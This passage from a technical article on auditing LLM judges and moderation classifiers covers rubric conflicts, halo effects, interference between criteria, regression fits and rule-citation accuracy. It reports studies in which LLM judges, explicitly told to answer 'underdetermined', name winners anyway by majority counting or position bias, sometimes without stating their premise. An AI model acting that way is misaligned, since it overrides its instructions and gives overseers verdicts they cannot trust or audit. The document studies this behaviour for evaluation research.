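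Narrowing the range of allowed weights never reverses a verdict the rubric had already reached, but the verdicts it adds are less reliable. With weights between 0.20 and 0.40, the rubric settled 756 more of the 30,425 comparisons than it did when a winner had to be at least as good on every criterion. Where people had a clear overall favourite, these added verdicts contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts reached under the stricter requirement.

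Recalculating the overall score under a few different weightings is a rougher version of the same check. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) did this with a 16-criterion Korean writing rubric, using several alternative weightings and scales. In its sample, essays by each of four LLMs stayed ahead of the students' essays every time, but the order of the LLMs changed.

This method assumes that merit on one criterion can make up for a fault on another, which isn't true of many moderation rules. If the forum removes every comment that demeans people for their nationality, that rule acts as a veto. Pan and colleagues point out that vetoes and ordered priorities need separate treatment. A clearly written veto is easy to audit, because the text alone determines what should happen once the judge has found a violation.

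### When the wording is the problem

A rubric can also fail to settle a verdict because its wording has more than one reasonable meaning. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three LLMs to check responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Any two agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. Two judges can therefore cite the same rule for a penalty but apply different standards, so an auditor needs to know how the judge interpreted the rule as well as which rule it cited.

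Reward models usually have no written rubric, but an auditor can compare their preferences with a set of principles afterwards. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o decide which of two responses followed each principle better. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs from two safety datasets. In the other pairs, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

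When the principles agreed on a pair, no weighting of them could justify choosing the other response. On HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, three reward models still chose the other response in 21–23% of these pairs, and the human annotators did so in 29%. Something outside the 21 principles seems to have influenced those choices, though some of the apparent departures may be GPT-4o's mistakes in interpreting the principles, and the annotators never saw the principles. When GPT-4o was the annotator, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because it had also interpreted them.

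### How judges fill the gap

Pan and colleagues use "silent value completion" to mean naming a winner without stating the premise the rubric left out. They built a test set, TradeoffBench, to measure it. The tasks are simple, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger, and the five criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In one pair, both responses are correct, but A exceeds the word limit and B omits a required fact.

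A judge could get such a pair wrong by misreading the responses, so in the main test it sees only which response did better on each criterion. Its instructions let it name a winner only if that response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on something, the judge must answer "underdetermined" and may not invent weights, set priorities or take a majority vote.

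Six open-weight judges, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 equal pairs. On the 1,345 conflicts, however, they named unsupported winners in 9% of cases (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). Some of this was position bias. For 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose whichever response came first, even when the order was swapped. Across the six judges, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and all of them followed the majority rule that the instructions had banned, favouring the response that had won on more criteria.

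Under majority counting, whether a rule violation decides a comparison can depend on other flaws in the reply. Suppose a chatbot reply demeans a nationality and has a worse tone than the other reply, but is more complete. It loses by two criteria to one. Without the demeaning remark the count would be tied, so the remark is a but-for cause of the loss. If the reply is also less accurate, it loses by three to one. It would still lose by two to one without the remark, so the remark is no longer a but-for cause.

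Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning switched on judged every possible combination of results on the five criteria, in several formats, and broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. In one, the model overlooked an entry, and in the other, it identified a four-to-one conflict but still named the majority's winner.

Many real rubrics lack an explicit rule, so the tests of GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, are more informative about ordinary use. The model read the full responses for 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 presentations. When the instructions left the trade-off unspecified but allowed "underdetermined" as an answer, it named a winner in 176 of them, even though its own criterion results showed a conflict every time. In 119 cases, or 29.8% of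 the 400, it named a winner without stating what decided the verdict. Fifty-two of those answers contained only the criterion results and a verdict.

The model again seems to have picked winners by counting criteria. It named a winner in 5% of presentations where each response won on one criterion, 66% where the count was two to one, and 96% where it was four to one. The tasks are artificial and were chosen because they contain conflicts, so the 29.8% doesn't show how often judges leave out a premise in normal use. On a small set of real chatbot responses, GPT-6.1-sol explained its choices more often, giving a reason for the trade-off in 29 of the 36 cases where it named a winner despite conflicting criterion results.

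On 23 pairs of real responses, four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 usable answers on these pairs. Every verdict was consistent with the rule and the model's own criterion results, but those results differed from the raters'.

An auditor who rescored the criteria and compared the new scores with the judge's verdict would therefore have blamed the wrong step. The same thing happens with human raters. When Pan and colleagues predicted raters' overall preferences from the raters' own criterion scores, 0.6% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other raters. To test whether a verdict follows from the criteria, the auditor should use the judge's own scores, and check separately whether those scores are right.

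### Predicting the verdict from the criterion scores

If a judge has scored many outputs, an auditor can estimate how it combines the criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, fitted a regression of the form

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison i, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion j, $\beta_j$ is the weight that best fits the data, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the criteria fail to predict. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case criteria interact. The quality of the fit is

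$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and an R² of 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average. Feuer and colleagues call the higher R² of the two versions "schematic adherence".

They applied this to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. Much of the variation in the verdicts was left unexplained:

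| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Adding the squares and products improved R² by only 0.02 to 0.04, so simple interactions between criteria don't explain the gap. The criteria were also hard to tell apart. For most pairs, the rank correlation was above 0.93, which Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse. Conciseness remained distinct, partly because the judges gave it little weight in the overall verdict.

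Collapse makes the fitted weights unreliable. When two criteria have an ordinary correlation of 0.93, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − 0.93²), or about 7.4, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The regression may predict the verdict well from the two together, yet tell us almost nothing about which one mattered. Asking a second judge may not help. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that LLM judges can agree with each other because their scores have collapsed in the same way.

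Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric they are given. That may be too strong, because the researchers told the judge to think about how much each criterion should count "for this particular task". A judge that did so would use different weights for a coding question and a poem, which a single set of fitted weights can't capture. Suppose a judge scores two unrelated criteria and bases the overall verdict entirely on the first for half of the tasks and on the second for the rest. Each verdict follows exactly from a criterion score, yet the best single regression gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and has an R² of only 0.50. The paper defines a version with separate weights for groups of similar questions, but the figures in the table come from a single fit.

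The distribution of scores can also make the fit worse. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) notes that LLM scores tend to be skewed and bunch near the middle of the scale, which makes regression weights less trustworthy. Averaging repeated runs can't recover differences between outputs that the judge's scores don't reflect.

These judges are old. The GPT-3.5 version dates from January 2024, GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, and the other two from early 2025. A follow-up by Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, used the same four. Current judges may do much better, but an auditor shouldn't assume that any particular one does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judge calls, found that replacing a judge can change how high it scores in general, how it treats individual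 criteria and how finely it distinguishes between outputs. These changes can occur independently, and a model being newer doesn't help predict their direction. The regression is easy to rerun, so it makes sense to fit it again for the judge and rubric in question.

### A good fit without sensitivity

More recent results look far better. Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?* (2026), tested four models with three prompts each on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. Criterion scores predicted the overall scores with R² between 0.755 and 0.934.

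But a good fit was only weak evidence that the models built the overall score from its parts. Bhat and Varma edited the texts to worsen particular traits, and found that a regression could fit a judge's scores well even when the judge was not sensitive to the trait they had worsened. Ranking the traits by fitted weight also gave an order that correlated weakly at best with people's. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.07 and 0.20.

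A likely reason is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the score for every criterion. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) describes it in the grading of language learners' essays. LLMs asked only for an overall score still closely matched the human scores for individual aspects of writing, in some cases better than when they were asked about the aspect itself. Since good writers tend to be good at most aspects of writing, a system can appear to assess grammar or vocabulary by tracking general ability.

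The regression can have a high R² even if the judge never uses the criterion scores to reach its verdict. Suppose a judge produces an overall score for each output, and its score on each of five criteria is that overall score plus independent random variation with half the variance. Averaging the five criterion scores cuts the variance of the random part to a tenth of the overall score's variance, so the regression has an R² of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. That is near the top of Bhat and Varma's range. If the overall score depends mostly on fluency, making the output less accurate will have little effect on either the overall score or the accuracy score.

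The two sets of results are compatible. R² measures whether the overall and criterion scores move together across outputs, which can happen because the judge combines the criteria or because one overall impression drives all the scores. A low R² can come from a judge that ignores its criteria or weighs them differently for each task. The two studies also used different rubrics and tasks, which probably matters more than the choice of model. In Bhat and Varma's experiments, rubric structure explained 17 times as much of the variance in how judges combined criteria as the choice of model did.

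The fit can also look much better for overall rankings than for individual verdicts. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses, R² rose to 0.998. The criteria explained individual verdicts as poorly as before, but the conversion had hidden most of the unexplained variation. A near-perfect fit between a benchmark's criteria and its rankings therefore gives an auditor very little information about why one response got a low score.

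### Using the fit on a single penalty

Even a high, accurately estimated R² is an average over many outputs, and rare features contribute little to it. Suppose the overall scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge deducts 2 points for swearing, which the rubric permits and which appears in 1% of replies. If swearing is unrelated to the criterion scores and they explain everything else, the penalty accounts for about 4% of the variance and R² is 0.96, yet the regression misses the cause of the 2-point drop in every reply that swears.

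An auditor can catch this case by looking at the individual reply. If the regression predicts 3.8 and the judge gave 1.8, something other than the criterion scores probably lowered the verdict. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the typical prediction error is about half a standard deviation at the bottom of Bhat and Varma's range, where R² is 0.755, and still about a quarter at the top. Errors of that size could easily decide whether a reply falls below a threshold.

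The more troublesome case is when the criterion scores fully account for the overall score, but the penalty is still attributed to the wrong rule. Suppose the swearing lowers the judge's general impression, and the judge also lowers the reply's score on a criterion that forbids contempt. The reply gets 2 on that criterion and 2 overall, where a version without the swearing would get 4 on both. The regression fits perfectly and attributes the penalty to the rule against contempt, although the reply shows no contempt and the rubric permits swearing. The judge's scores for this reply would not reveal the mistake, so the auditor has to read the reply against the criterion, or remove the swearing and score it again.

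An attribution can be sound even if a regression on the criterion scores predicts the overall scores poorly. For example, a single regression may fit poorly if a judge follows a written rule to give the lowest overall score to any reply that demeans a nationality, but otherwise chooses its weights task by task. If the judge records a violation, gives the lowest score, and gives a normal score once someone removes the remark, the attribution is sound regardless of the R² for the whole dataset. When a judge states the weights it used for a task, the auditor can also multiply them by the criterion scores and check whether the total matches the verdict. This tests the arithmetic of the disputed penalty, which a regression over thousands of other outputs can't do, but it doesn't test whether the criterion scores are accurate.

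## Checking that each criterion is judged on its own

A judge's criterion scores help with attribution only if each score depends on its own criterion alone. Suppose a chatbot reply is factually correct but demeans people for their nationality, and an LLM judge gives it 1 out of 5 for respect and 2 out of 5 for accuracy. If the demeaning remark lowered both scores, the developers will look for a nonexistent factual error, and their statistics will include a false accuracy failure.

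The remark could have lowered the accuracy score through the halo effect, by worsening the judge's general impression of the reply. Or, if the judge assessed both criteria in one call, the wording of the respect criterion, or what the judge had just written about it, could have affected the accuracy verdict. Auditors can test for this second effect by comparing isolated scoring, where each criterion gets its own call, with joint scoring, where the judge assesses the whole rubric at once. Isolated scoring removes the other criteria from the prompt but leaves the remark in the reply, so it can't rule out the halo effect.

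### Separating halo from true correlation

Criterion scores can move together because of the halo effect or because good qualities often occur together. Either could explain why Feuer and colleagues found near-identical criterion scores, and why *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* reports that LLMs' overall scores closely match human scores for single aspects of writing.

To separate the two, researchers estimate what each score should have been and look at what is left over. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for essay grading with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. The model describes how likely a judge is to give score category k rather than the one below it:

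$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the overall quality of essay n, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of judge j, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of criterion d, $\rho_r$ is an adjustment for repeat run r, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching category k. These values give an expected score. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one, in standard units.

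Suppose the model expects an essay to get 120 points for language and 120 for argument, and a judge gives it 160 for both, leaving two residuals of 40. If a judge's residuals on different criteria rise and fall together over many essays, the estimated quality of the essays doesn't fully explain why its scores are related. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals over all pairs of criteria. It is near 0 if the residuals are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

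The statistic measures more than halo, because the model has only one quality value per essay. If a judge disagrees with the other judges about how good an essay is, its residuals will move together even if it has sound reasons on every criterion.

### Halo in twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis for the August 2026 audit before collecting data. The main part used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which scores essays on five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The twelve judges were three versions of Claude Sonnet, two of Claude Opus, Claude Haiku 4.5, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B. Each judge scored every essay three times, giving all five scores in one short answer with no room for reasoning.

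Mean residual halo was 0.264, with the lowest value for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (0.15) and the highest for Nova 2 Lite (0.49). The raw correlations between criterion scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, so using them to measure halo would have greatly overestimated it.

For a human baseline, Sunkavalli used trained raters' scores on two sets of English essays from ASAP, a public corpus. Their average was 0.148, and the judges exceeded it by just enough to meet the pre-registered margin of 0.10. But the people and the judges had graded different essays with different criteria. Sunkavalli then had eleven of the judges grade the ASAP essays on the human raters' criteria, and the result reversed:

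| Comparison | LLM judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Set 7, same criteria | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8, same criteria | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not pre-registered and came after the first result was known.

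The human raters' halo values rose sharply between the two comparisons, even though nobody had marked the essays again. A likely reason is that the first model estimated essay quality from the human scores alone, so its estimates included much of each rater's general impression, while the second relied mostly on the LLM judges' scores, which left more of that impression in the residuals. A halo value therefore means little by itself, and there is no cut-off below which a judge can be trusted to score each criterion separately.

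Comparing the same judge under two conditions is more informative. Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges rescore 125 of the ENEM essays with a separate call for each criterion. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. So sharing a call seems to have caused around half of the measured halo. The rest could come from the essays themselves, from disagreement about their quality, or from an overall impression that each judge forms again in every call.

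### When other criteria change the verdict

If a judge treats each criterion independently, its verdict on a criterion will be the same whatever else is in the rubric. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study from August by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, writes this as

$$M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R')[r]$$

where M is the judge, c is the conversation, and R and R′ are any two rubrics that contain criterion r. Rubric interference is any departure from this rule. The researchers used four operations to look for it:

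| Operation | Change to the rubric | What a changed verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | From one criterion to several | The other criteria have some effect |
| Subsetting | From a small set to a larger one that contains it | The effect depends on how many criteria there are, or which |
| Reordering | Same criteria, different order | Position matters |
| Unrelated additions | Criteria from other conversations added | Irrelevant text is enough to change the verdict |

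The hardest test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria. For Qwen3-32B, isolated and joint scoring gave the same verdict on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs of the same evaluation agreed at a rate of 0.98 or more, so random variation doesn't explain the disagreement.

The 36% makes single verdicts look less reliable than they were. Isolated and joint scoring agreed on 88.7% of individual verdicts, but a conversation counts as a match only if all its verdicts agree. If each verdict had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, a conversation with nine criteria would match about 34% of the time. The 36% may also be imprecise. The researchers set aside a tenth of the 500 conversations for testing, and with 50 conversations, a result of 36% is compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 50%.

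Smaller models did worse, with Llama-3.1-8B matching fully in only 8% of conversations. Reasoning before answering didn't help in the one case the researchers report. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-14B matched fully in 23% of cases without reasoning and 22% with it.

Splitting a rubric into smaller groups of criteria may not help much. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's verdicts from judging criteria together agreed with its verdicts from judging them one at a time 89.5% of the time with two criteria in the prompt, and 88.4% with eight. On ResearchQA, agreement fell more as the number of criteria grew, from 84% to 76%.

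The results for the other operations make it harder to blame a particular criterion. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B changed 10% of its verdicts when the researchers reordered the criteria and 11% when they added unrelated ones, about the same as for expansion. Much of the interference may therefore come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. If the accuracy score falls when the respect criterion is present, the auditor still has to check whether an irrelevant criterion would lower it too.

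Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied the effect of criterion order in more detail by having six open-weight judges score stories on six criteria and summaries on four. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list. At most, moving a criterion shifted its average score by 0.80 on a five-point scale, which could easily turn a pass into a fail.

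*RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, recommends scoring each dimension separately, partly because an anomalous score in a joint evaluation can spread to several dimensions.

### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The Peking University and Tencent researchers also tried to remove interference by training the judge to imitate its own scoring of each criterion in isolation. Their method, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), has the judge write a joint evaluation of all the criteria, then splits the text into one analysis per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge processes each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards those of the copy. A separate term in the training objective preserves the format and the verdict lines.

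SARA raised Qwen3-8B's share of full matches on ResearchQA from 22% to 59%. In ten examples from Qwen3-14B, the trained model also attended less to its analyses of other criteria while writing each new one, as intended.

SARA did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where full matches stayed at 36% and agreement on individual verdicts slipped from 88.7% to 88.1%. The researchers suggest that this model was already fairly consistent and that yes-or-no verdicts give a weaker training signal than graded scores. SARA also worked less well with reasoning switched on. Qwen3-14B's full matches on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%, compared with 23% to 52% without reasoning. Reasoning text tends to mix several criteria in one paragraph, which makes it hard to split.

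Consistency didn't always bring better verdicts. After training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, on 73.1% of joint verdicts on HealthBench, down from 77.3%. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an auditor who can only query a commercial judge can't use it.

### Measuring changes against noise

A changed verdict is evidence of interference only if the judge doesn't change its mind as often when nothing else has changed. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured both on newer models, using 5,003 combinations of output and criterion from seven benchmarks. They also reran the joint evaluations for about a tenth of the outputs. The last column gives the difference between the two rates on those outputs alone:

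| Judge | Changed between isolated and joint | Changed when joint scoring was rerun | Excess over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points |

More than half of the apparent interference was noise, but the excess over noise was statistically significant for all three judges. The isolated and joint runs were eight days apart, so changes to the hosted models could explain part of that excess. If Qwen3-32B's 0.98 agreement rate applies to individual verdicts, its excess on HealthBench was at least 9 points, close to the figures for Luna and DeepSeek.

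Agreement between the two modes varied widely by task. Luna gave the same verdict in both modes 88% of the time on HealthBench but only 61% on ELLIPSE, a set of English learners' essays. An auditor should therefore measure interference on the platform's own content and rubric.

For a single yes-or-no verdict, the calculation is simple. Let p be the chance that the judge reports a violation in isolated scoring and q the chance in joint scoring. The rate of disagreement between the modes, minus the average rate within them, is

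$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

Suppose the chance of a violation verdict is 0.10 in one mode (p) and 0.60 in the other (q). The modes then disagree 58% of the time, while two runs in the same mode disagree 33% of the time on average. The excess disagreement is 25 points, even though the chance of a violation verdict differs by 50 points. Over many verdicts, an excess of 4 points could mean that 4% of them reversed completely, or that the chance of a violation verdict shifted by 20 points in every case. The auditor can't tell from the overall rate which penalties are affected, and so has to rerun the disputed ones.

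### Testing a disputed verdict

Suppose a platform marks down a reply for contempt, and the auditor suspects that a criterion about professional tone was responsible. A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Use the platform's model version, prompt and settings. Score the reply 20 times on contempt alone and 20 times with the full rubric.
2. Compare the share of violation verdicts. With 2 out of 20 in isolation and 12 out of 20 with the full rubric, the difference is about four standard errors, too large to put down to chance.
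3. Score contempt together with the tone criterion only, then with an unrelated criterion of similar length. If the tone criterion raises the share of violations and the unrelated one doesn't, there is good reason to blame the tone criterion.
4. Repeat the comparison on a sample of other replies, to see whether the problem is general.

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable word, so repeated runs barely differ. The auditor can then shuffle the criteria to see how much their order affects the joint verdict. Xu and colleagues found that random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the wider sample, the most informative replies are good on one criterion and bad on another. Rao and Callison-Burch built such conflicts into CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations, so that a judge relying on overall quality would make visible mistakes.

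The results determine how much weight the verdict can bear:

| Violations with the criterion alone | Violations with the full rubric | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always | Almost always | The other criteria aren't needed for the verdict. It can support an attribution if a person agrees that the reply breaks the rule. |
| Rarely | Usually | The verdict depends on the rest of the prompt, so the penalty shouldn't be attributed to this criterion. |
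| Usually | Rarely | The reply may break the rule, but this criterion probably added little to the penalty. |
| About half the time | About half the time | The verdict is borderline. The auditor should report the share of runs. |

If the platform scores all the criteria together, the joint verdict produced the penalty. Scoring one criterion alone shows only what the same judge would have decided without the others.

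A verdict in the top row can still depend on a permitted feature, such as swearing. Judging contempt in isolation could make this worse, because without a tone criterion, the swearing can affect only the contempt verdict. The auditor has to edit the reply to rule this out.

In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, isolated scoring took 4.9 times as many requests as joint scoring but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the money went on the text the judges generated, which they had to produce for every criterion in either mode. The repeated runs are a bigger expense, since testing one criterion on one reply takes 40 calls before any controls, while testing all ten criteria of a rubric takes 220. A platform could afford this for an appeal but not for every reply.

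### When isolated verdicts are wrong

The main objection to using isolated verdicts as a reference is that they can be consistent and still wrong. They don't seem to be more accurate in general. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first response better, second response better, or tie). Judging each criterion in a separate call lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they also had to explain them. Only one annotator labeled each pair, so the labels contain some error.

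Rao and Callison-Burch also found little difference in accuracy. Joint scoring was ahead by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek, but without the ELLIPSE essays, Luna and Gemini were slightly more accurate when they scored each criterion separately. One explanation is that other criteria sometimes provide useful context. A judge given separate criteria for tone and contempt may better distinguish what belongs under each.

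Repeating an isolated verdict doesn't show that the judge is applying the criterion correctly. Sunkavalli found that most of the essay judges gave highly reproducible scores from a single run, yet their correlations with the human scores were only 0.47 to 0.56. A judge can also be stable because the criterion has little effect on its verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing a criterion's meaning reversed the verdict in only 17% of cases in one test and 32% in another.

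Decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, process all the criteria in one request, so the questions could influence each other. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two such models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, but did not test for this influence. Jev judged all nine of the study's test sets for about 6 cents, while the LLM judges cost between 16 and 325 times as much. Jev's accuracy was significantly worse than an isolated LLM judge's in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and significantly better in another 4.

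The two kinds of scorer also made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how the three LLM judges, working in isolation, had decided the 84 graded verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors are debatable, because human raters disagreed about most of the outputs in Jev's sample that had several raters.

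Even so, agreement between judges is weak evidence that a penalty is right. On ELLIPSE, human raters put 36% of scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the isolated LLM judges put at most 4% there. An auditor who asked Jev and the LLM judges about a low essay score would find that they agree, but that could be because they are all severe. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, and asking more judges to apply the same criteria wouldn't reveal that. The auditor would need to compare a sample of isolated verdicts with those of people who know how the platform applies its rules.

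## Whether moderation models name the right rule

A moderation model can correctly detect that a comment breaks the rules but misidentify which ones. Models are much better at detecting whether content breaks any rule than at naming every rule it breaks. This matters to auditors because platforms often record the rule the model cited when they remove a comment, and that record is a natural place to start when working out what the penalty was for.

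### Scoring a list of rules

Suppose the forum forbids demeaning people for their nationality, making threats, and publishing private information. A classifier checks five comments:

| Comment | Rules it breaks | Rules the classifier names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nationality | Nationality |
| 2 | Nationality, threats | Nationality |
| 3 | Nationality, private information | Nationality |
| 4 | Threats | Nationality |
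| 5 | None | None |

The classifier correctly flags the four bad comments and not the fifth. But it labels all four as violations of the nationality rule, whatever else they contain.

Exact match is the share of items for which the whole list of rules is right. Only comments 1 and 5 qualify, so the score is 40%.

The F1 score gives credit for partly correct lists. If TP is the number of times the classifier correctly names a rule, FP the number of times it names one that the comment didn't break, and FN the number of times it misses one, then

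$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Micro-F1 adds up the counts for all the rules before applying the formula, so common rules dominate it. Here, 3 correct names, 1 wrong name and 3 misses give 6/10, or 0.60. Macro-F1 applies the formula to each rule separately and averages the results, so rare rules count as much as common ones. The nationality rule gets 6/7, or 0.86, and the other two get 0, so the average is 0.29.

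Coverage is the average share of broken rules that the classifier names, taken over only the comments that break a rule. The four shares are 1, ½, ½ and 0, so coverage is 0.50. Citing a rule that a comment didn't break does not lower coverage, so a classifier that cited all three rules for each of the four bad comments would have a coverage of 1.00 but an exact match of only 20%.

For a single penalty, the most useful figure is the precision for the cited rule. This classifier cites the nationality rule four times and is right three times, so a citation of that rule has a 75% chance of being correct. The chance that the content broke that rule and no other is only 25%.

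The output format can prevent a model from listing every rule a comment breaks. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard includes one format with a single category field and another with a list of rule identifiers. With only the category field, the record for comment 2 would omit a rule even if the model had recognised both.

The gap between detecting violations and naming the right rule can be almost as wide in real systems as in the invented classifier. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested the decision model Jev on HateModerate, a set of sentences labelled under 41 rules from Facebook's hate-speech policy. With the full policy in its prompt, Jev flagged 98.2% of the violating sentences but chose the right rule for only 27.6%. When the prompt also included five similar sentences and the past decisions on them, Jev chose the right rule for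 54.3%, while detection fell to 96.5%. The examples seem to have given Jev information about how the annotators applied the rules that was missing from the written policy.

Laya, an open-source decision model, flagged 100% of the violating sentences and chose the right rule for 10.4% of them. Its overall accuracy was 59.3%, which implies that it flagged nearly every sentence, including those that broke no rule.

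### Several violations in one text

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for content that breaks several rules at once and for rules that change between platforms. They took texts from public datasets and had Grok-3 merge related fragments, so that many texts would contain more than one violation. DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o then labelled the texts, and human experts decided the cases where all three disagreed.

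Task A has 1,400 texts and 12 rules. Of these texts, 420 are harmless and 980 break at least one rule, and 81% of the 980 break two or more. The model has to list every broken rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1 but only 0.54 on macro-F1, and other models had similar gaps:

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Coverage | Harmless texts cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
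| GLM-4.5, without reasoning | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, without reasoning | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that models catch common violations and overlook rare ones that occur alongside them. Overlooking rare violations affects macro-F1 so much because the five rarest labels (socioeconomic class, body-shaming, disability, age and drug abuse) determine 42% of the score, though they make up only 11% of all labels. "Insult" alone makes up 30%. There are only 34 drug-abuse labels, so a few disputed ones could noticeably change a model's score on that rule.

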